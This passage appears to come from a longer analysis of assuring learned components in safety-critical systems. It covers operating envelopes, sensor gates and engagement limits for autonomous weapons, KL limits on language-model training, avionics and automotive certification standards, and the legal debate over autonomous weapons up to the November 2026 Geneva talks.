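Conformal prediction assumes that the measured errors and future ones come from the same distribution, so engineers have to state an operating envelope, the conditions under which people may use the system. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until a valid contract exists. Researchers used this procedure to find safe ranges of lighting and sun angle for automated landing. A clock and a map are enough to check the sun's angle, but not to rule out wet tarmac or skid marks over the centre line.

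Trials on real aircraft can test such assumptions. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated a learned taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan in a project with the European Union's aviation regulator.

### A gate on a measured quantity

A simpler limit is a physical gate, which blocks the system from acting unless a measured quantity passes a threshold. Suppose a mine has a camera and a trained tank recogniser, and 10,000 vehicles that are not tanks drive over it. If the recogniser wrongly reports a tank for 0.5% of them, the expected number of wrong activations is 50. The engineers then add a rule that the mine can fire only if the load is above 20 tonnes, and 2% of the 10,000 vehicles are that heavy.

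If weight is unrelated to the recogniser's mistakes, 2% of the 50 wrongly recognised vehicles will also pass the gate:

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 1.

But the recogniser may mostly mistake tracked excavators for tanks, and excavators are heavy. The gate lets 200 of the 10,000 vehicles through, and all 50 that the recogniser mistakes for tanks could be among them. In that case, the gate prevents none of the wrong activations.

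The gate limits wrong activations to 200 even if an enemy finds a way to make every vehicle look like a tank to the recogniser, because the limit depends only on the weight sensor and the traffic.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor to reduce shared faults, but this does not guarantee that the errors are independent. Engineers can check for overlap by weighing the vehicles that the recogniser gets wrong, since weighing ordinary traffic would not reveal it. If they find 50 misrecognised vehicles and none passes the gate, the 95% upper bound on the share that would pass is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. The expected number of wrong activations could then still be about three.

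### Limits for weapons, policies and platforms

Limiting the area and time a weapon covers reduces the number of vehicles it encounters. If two civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, a weapon covering 100 square kilometres for 50 hours encounters 10,000 of them. It wrongly attacks about 50 if it has an error rate of 0.5% and no gate. If it covers 10 square kilometres for five hours, it encounters 100 and wrongly attacks 0.5 on average. A commander can also check a small area for buses or snow shortly before using the weapon. Lawyers also want such limits, for separate reasons.

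A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage even if the error rate is far higher than expected. All these limits rely on a safe fallback, which for many weapons is to stop firing. Holding fire is not always safe for a missile-defence battery, since the incoming object may be a real missile.

Developers can limit how strongly they optimise a language model against a reward model. If the starting policy gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-n selection with 16 answers returns a dangerous answer at most 1.6% of the time, even if the reward model always scores dangerous answers highest.

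A limit on KL divergence, the measure of how far training has moved the policy, gives a similar guarantee. If p is the old rate of dangerous answers, q is the new rate and K is the divergence, then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

With p at 0.1%, the highest possible values of q are:

| KL divergence | Highest possible rate of dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
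| 1 | 22% |
| 6.25 | 94% |

Real training may do much better than this worst case. But in the earlier example of reward overoptimisation, true quality peaked at a divergence of 6.25, where this limit guarantees almost nothing. The limit also helps little if the starting policy often fails. In the drawer task, the starting policy pulled the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, and that rate could reach 32% at a divergence of only 0.1.

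The guarantee also needs evidence. Developers can estimate the divergence from the two policies' probabilities, but they have to measure the starting rate of dangerous answers by testing on the same mix of prompts users will send.

Content platforms can use human review as the fallback. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 mistakes on 100,000 posts, and 600 of those mistakes are among the 3,000 posts with borderline scores. If people review those 3,000 posts and are right 90% of the time, they make 300 mistakes. The total falls from 1,000 to 700, including 400 classifier mistakes that reviewers don't see because the scores weren't borderline.

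The monitor in this arrangement is the classifier's own score, so it is much weaker than a position sensor. A platform can add switches based on quantities it can count. For example, it could send every post with more than 10,000 views to a reviewer, whatever its score, or pause automatic removals if their number suddenly doubles.

### When the misjudgement is the harm

When an aircraft is taxiing, a wrong estimate does no harm until the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and engineers can define that event in metres. When a platform wrongly removes a victim's account of abuse as hate speech, the decision itself does the harm. To prevent it, a monitor would have to recognise hate speech better than the classifier does.

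*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing run-time filters mainly protect the vehicle, for example from collisions. It proposes also checking that a command leaves the mission achievable, meaning that the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These checks are useful, but they still concern places and quantities, so an armed drone could pass all of them and attack a school bus.

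Suppose five tanks accompany the 10,000 civilian vehicles, and the recogniser identifies all five. Without a gate or an engagement limit, the weapon attacks the five tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, so 91% of its attacks are on civilian vehicles. If it is limited to two attacks and the vehicles arrive in random order, it attacks an average of 1.8 civilian vehicles. The limit saves many lives, but on average 91% of the attacks are still on civilian vehicles.

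## How certifiers and weapons reviewers judge learned components

An aircraft maker can't put software into an airliner's flight controls until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe enough. A state that wants a new weapon has to decide whether using it would be lawful. The people who make these decisions are used to evidence that starts from a written requirement, so they have to decide what to accept instead when a component is learned.

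### From a requirement to a line of code

DO-178C, the avionics standard that requires MC/DC tests for the most critical software, mostly concerns how makers develop a program. The maker first works out the worst consequence of a failure. The software has to meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic (Level A) and 26 if it would be minor (Level D).

Suppose a program has to warn pilots who descend too low with the wheels up. Its development goes through these steps:

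1. Engineers write a high-level requirement, such as "warn when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the wheels up".
2. They break it into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn directly into code, such as "average the last three altitude readings and compare the result with 500".
3. Programmers write the code, and reviewers check it against the low-level requirements.
4. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run.

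Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every line of code back to a requirement. If they find a line that checks airspeed but no requirement that involves airspeed, the maker has to delete the line or justify it.

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, as in the Collins demonstration. "The estimate must be within 1 m" is a good high-level requirement, and the code that multiplies and adds is easy to trace. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can write a requirement for an individual weight, because its value is simply a result of training. The high-level requirement also doesn't specify which pictures the testers should use.

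One option is to treat the trained network as the low-level requirement. Reviewers can then check that the aircraft's computer performs the same calculation as the network, because rounding can change the results. Drafts of ARP6983/ED-324, a joint aviation standard from the American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, use a written description of the trained model as this requirement. They cover only models that stop learning before installation. Reviewers can confirm this way that the code matches the model, but they have only test results as evidence that the model meets the 1 m requirement.

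### Evidence about the data

The newer standards are meant to strengthen that connection with evidence about the data and the training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance. Under its 2024 guidance, the maker describes the operating envelope as a list of parameters with ranges, derives data requirements from that list, and shows that the training and test data cover it. As with subgroup tests, the number of combinations to cover grows quickly. The maker must also argue that performance on the test data will carry over to new data from the same envelope. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal to turn the guidance into regulatory material.

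AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, includes a detailed public example of a car detecting pedestrians at a crossing. From 50 m away, the detector must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position and miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five. The data must be relevant (pictures of roads from a car's viewpoint), complete (a sufficient range of weather, pedestrians and partly hidden figures), accurate (correct labels and tight boxes) and balanced. The developers have no access to the separate data used for verification.

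The distances in this example are exact, but "pedestrian" is undefined, and someone has to judge what counts as a "sufficient range". AMLAS requires developers to write down that judgment and defend it in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A reviewer who thinks the pictures include too few children can then point to the claim that fails.

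ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published for road vehicles in December 2024, also requires an assurance argument. Older car standards separately cover faults, such as a broken chip, and harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. A missed pedestrian is usually the second kind of problem. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for datasets, with requirements, design, checking and maintenance, much as for a car part. Developers have to analyse how gaps and wrong labels in the data could lead to an accident, and keep monitoring the system after release.

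The people who write an assurance case usually want the product approved, which makes the case less reliable. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job" and found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. That case concerned fuel and hot pipes, which engineers can inspect directly. An argument that a million photographs represent the world's roads is easier to get wrong and harder for an outsider to check.

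### What regulators have approved

Regulators have been most willing to approve learned components when a person checks the output, or when they can test the whole machine. By 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,000 entries, many of them for software that marks up scans for a doctor to read. In 2021 Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could drive by itself in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The UN regulation behind that approval sets tests for the car's behaviour, for example when another vehicle cuts in, but doesn't require anyone to explain a network's weights.

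Aviation has moved more cautiously. The Collins and Boeing taxiing systems were demonstrations, and EASA's 2024 guidance covers only applications that assist a person or work alongside one. Aviation is cautious because testing alone cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and the evidence that would come from examining the program itself is largely missing for a learned component.

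### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state's own officials carry out the review, and the state doesn't have to get outside approval or publish its reasoning. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

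Reviewers have to ask, among other things, whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users can't direct it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, updated March 2026) explains that a weapon that selects its own targets passes this test only if people can use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. That depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how well the sensors detect what the profile requires, how reliable the software and fuze are, and how accurately the weapon strikes.

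A lawyer can compare a written target profile directly with the legal definition of a military objective. A mine's profile of "heavier than 150 kg" plainly includes things that aren't military objectives, so the lawyer knows that the mine's lawful use depends on where soldiers lay it. With a learned profile, the lawyer can only compare the definition with a sample of the objects that the recogniser has accepted and rejected so far.

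### American rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises its requirements:

- The weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.
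- Operators must have training in what the system can and can't do.
- If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, it has to go through testing again.
- Three senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development, and three must approve it before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent military need.

The directive defines its categories by the operator's role, not by the technology. A missile is semi-autonomous if its recogniser homes in on a vehicle the operator picked out, but autonomous if the same recogniser chooses the vehicle. The directive does not cover mines. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the definition determines which review a weapon receives.

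In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers, which makes them harder to hide.

The rules may already have changed, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a yearly review after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

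A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that compressed testing or limited human judgment. Michael Horowitz, the former official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, was less concerned. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to put reliability first, but he also wanted Congress to write the human role into law.

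The memorandum's definitions set a demanding standard. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and random tests can support a claim of that. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which random tests can't measure and which radar recognisers failed to do in new scenes.

A draft defence bill that a Senate committee completed in June 2026 would write the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also require weapons to record their target selection data and logic. For a mine with a recorder, this could be one line showing a load of 163 kg and a limit of 150 kg. A learned recogniser could store the picture, the score and the version of the weights. Investigators could use these to repeat the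 decision exactly, but would not know the reason for it.

The bill would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work as anticipated. That same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request.

### What a commander has to foresee

Many lawyers doubt that any amount of testing can make a learned target profile lawful. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

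1. People have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they can't hand that judgment to a machine.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. The user therefore has to make the judgment before activating it, for every strike it might carry out.
3. To do that, the user has to foresee what will trigger the weapon.
4. If the target profile is learned, nobody may be able to inspect it and find out.
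5. The user may therefore be unable to make the judgment, and in that case must not use the weapon.

The ICRC accepts all four premises. It treats activation as the start of each attack, just as a treaty on mines treats the laying of a mine. Users must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, such as a bus service resuming in the morning.

Sari (2026), a law professor at Exeter, disputes part of the second premise in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Additional Protocol I requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the actual person or object. Nobody can do the last step until the weapon has found a particular target, such as a vehicle, so nobody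 can complete the verification at activation.

This is a problem for defenders of autonomous weapons as well as for the ICRC. The rule against disproportionate attacks applies only once the target is known to be a military objective. If verification is incomplete at activation, a commander can't finish the proportionality assessment then either. Either a person who stays involved or the machine must do the rest of the work later.

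The fourth premise is true of most image recognisers, but not of every learned system. When a classifier's inputs are a few measured quantities, such as speed and altitude, a commander may be able to rely on a verifier's proof of which inputs will not trigger it.

The third premise is the crux, because "foresee what will trigger the weapon" could require a commander to know which objects will trigger it, or only how often the wrong ones will. The law gives some support to each reading. Proportionality compares the military advantage with the civilian harm that a commander expects, and multiplying an error rate by the traffic is a reasonable way to estimate that harm. But verification is about a particular target, and an error rate of 0.5% doesn't show whether the vehicle now in front of the weapon is a bus.

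### What the ICRC would ban and restrict

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using an unpredictable weapon to "blind firing".

It is unclear how many learned recognisers this would cover. The ICRC's clearest example is a weapon whose machine learning changes its behaviour after activation, which developers could easily prevent in most of today's recognisers by freezing the weights. But the ICRC also objects to opaque systems in general. For complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as probabilities, it finds it "difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects". If that reasoning applied to every system that people can predict only statistically, it would rule out almost any image recogniser.

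The argument would also rule out artillery, whose shells land somewhere within a spread. Lawyers accept that spread because it surrounds a point the gunner chose, whereas a recogniser's mistakes don't surround anything a commander can mark on a map. Still, limits on area, time and number of attacks can contain the effects of those mistakes, and the ICRC's wording is about effects. A frozen recogniser used within tight limits might therefore pass, depending on how strictly reviewers read "sufficiently".

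The ICRC proposes limits of this kind for all other autonomous weapons. The weapons could be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, for a limited time and over a limited area, with a person able to intervene and switch them off. These limits would also cover weapons that use hand-specified target signatures. The paper notes that militaries already use most autonomous weapons this way, apart from mines.

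The targets would have to be military objectives by nature, such as warships, radars and missiles. Other objects become military objectives only through their use or intended use. A delivery van may be civilian on Monday and carry ammunition on Tuesday while looking exactly the same. No recogniser could label it correctly on both days from a picture, however good its training data, because the correct label depends on how the van is being used, which the picture doesn't show.

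### Judging a weapon by its results

The United States puts more weight on measured performance. A 2018 American paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service argues that automated target recognition can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood writes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that explanations of a model mainly help its designers and troubleshooters, and matter far less to its users in the field.

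This reply is quite persuasive. In the earlier example, 2% of 10,000 civilian vehicles weigh more than 20 tonnes. A mine with a written 20-tonne threshold would attack all 200 of those, while a recogniser with a 0.5% error rate would attack 50 of the 10,000. The threshold is much easier to understand but would cause four times as many attacks on civilian vehicles, so a legal rule that always preferred the readable profile would be hard to defend.

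But the figure of 50 is less reliable than the figure of 200. A commander can check the 200 by counting the heavy lorries on the road, or change it predictably by closing the road to them. The figure of 50 holds only if the traffic, ground and weather resemble those in the tests. If the error rate rises to 5% in a new place, the recogniser will attack 500. Measured performance can therefore replace inspection only within conditions that the testers covered and the commander can check, and an enemy will try to push the weapon outside those conditions.

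### Opaque soldiers

People can't inspect a soldier's brain either. A soldier who recognises a tank could not write down the condition that the picture met, and may invent a reason afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they do people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers who are frightened or want revenge.

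The comparison is fair for recognition. However, a commander can ask a soldier beforehand what they would do about a tank with a white flag, and usually get a useful answer. Soldiers also differ from one another, while copies of a model share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each encounter a bus of a new type, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a military vehicle and attacking it. They will attack about ten buses. If 1,000 drones carry the same recogniser instead, and there is a 1% chance that it misclassifies this type of bus, the average is also ten, but there is a 99% chance that they attack none and a 1% chance that they attack all 1,000.

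The ICRC's objection concerns accountability, not who recognises tanks better. The law applies to human beings, who remain accountable for an attack, and a court can try a soldier. This doesn't refute Arkin's point about accuracy, but it means a better error rate alone would not satisfy the first premise.

### Whether existing law is enough

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that states should adapt the existing laws of war to autonomous weapons instead of banning them. The United States and Russia have taken a similar position in the UN talks. On this view, a weapon that users can't aim is already unlawful, so a treaty would add little and might outlaw systems that could spare civilians.

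The ICRC agrees with much of this, but holds that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, including some opaque ones. It wants a treaty largely to make the limits clear. The disagreement is about who decides what "sufficiently" predictable means. Without a shared rule, each state's reviewers set their own standard, usually in secret. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgment, which a 2018 US government paper describes as a flexible term with no single level for every situation. That flexibility is sensible for rules that cover both missile defence and hunting drones, but it gives a reviewer no error rate, test size or list of conditions to apply to a learned recogniser.

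### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

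About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

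The experts will start with a definition that doesn't distinguish learned profiles from written ones. A draft that the chair of the talks circulated in June 2026, quoted by Sari, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. That could include both a missile-defence battery with written ranges for speed and descent angle and a drone with a trained tank recogniser. If the rules are to require different evidence for the two, the experts will have to write that into the requirements on predictability and testing.
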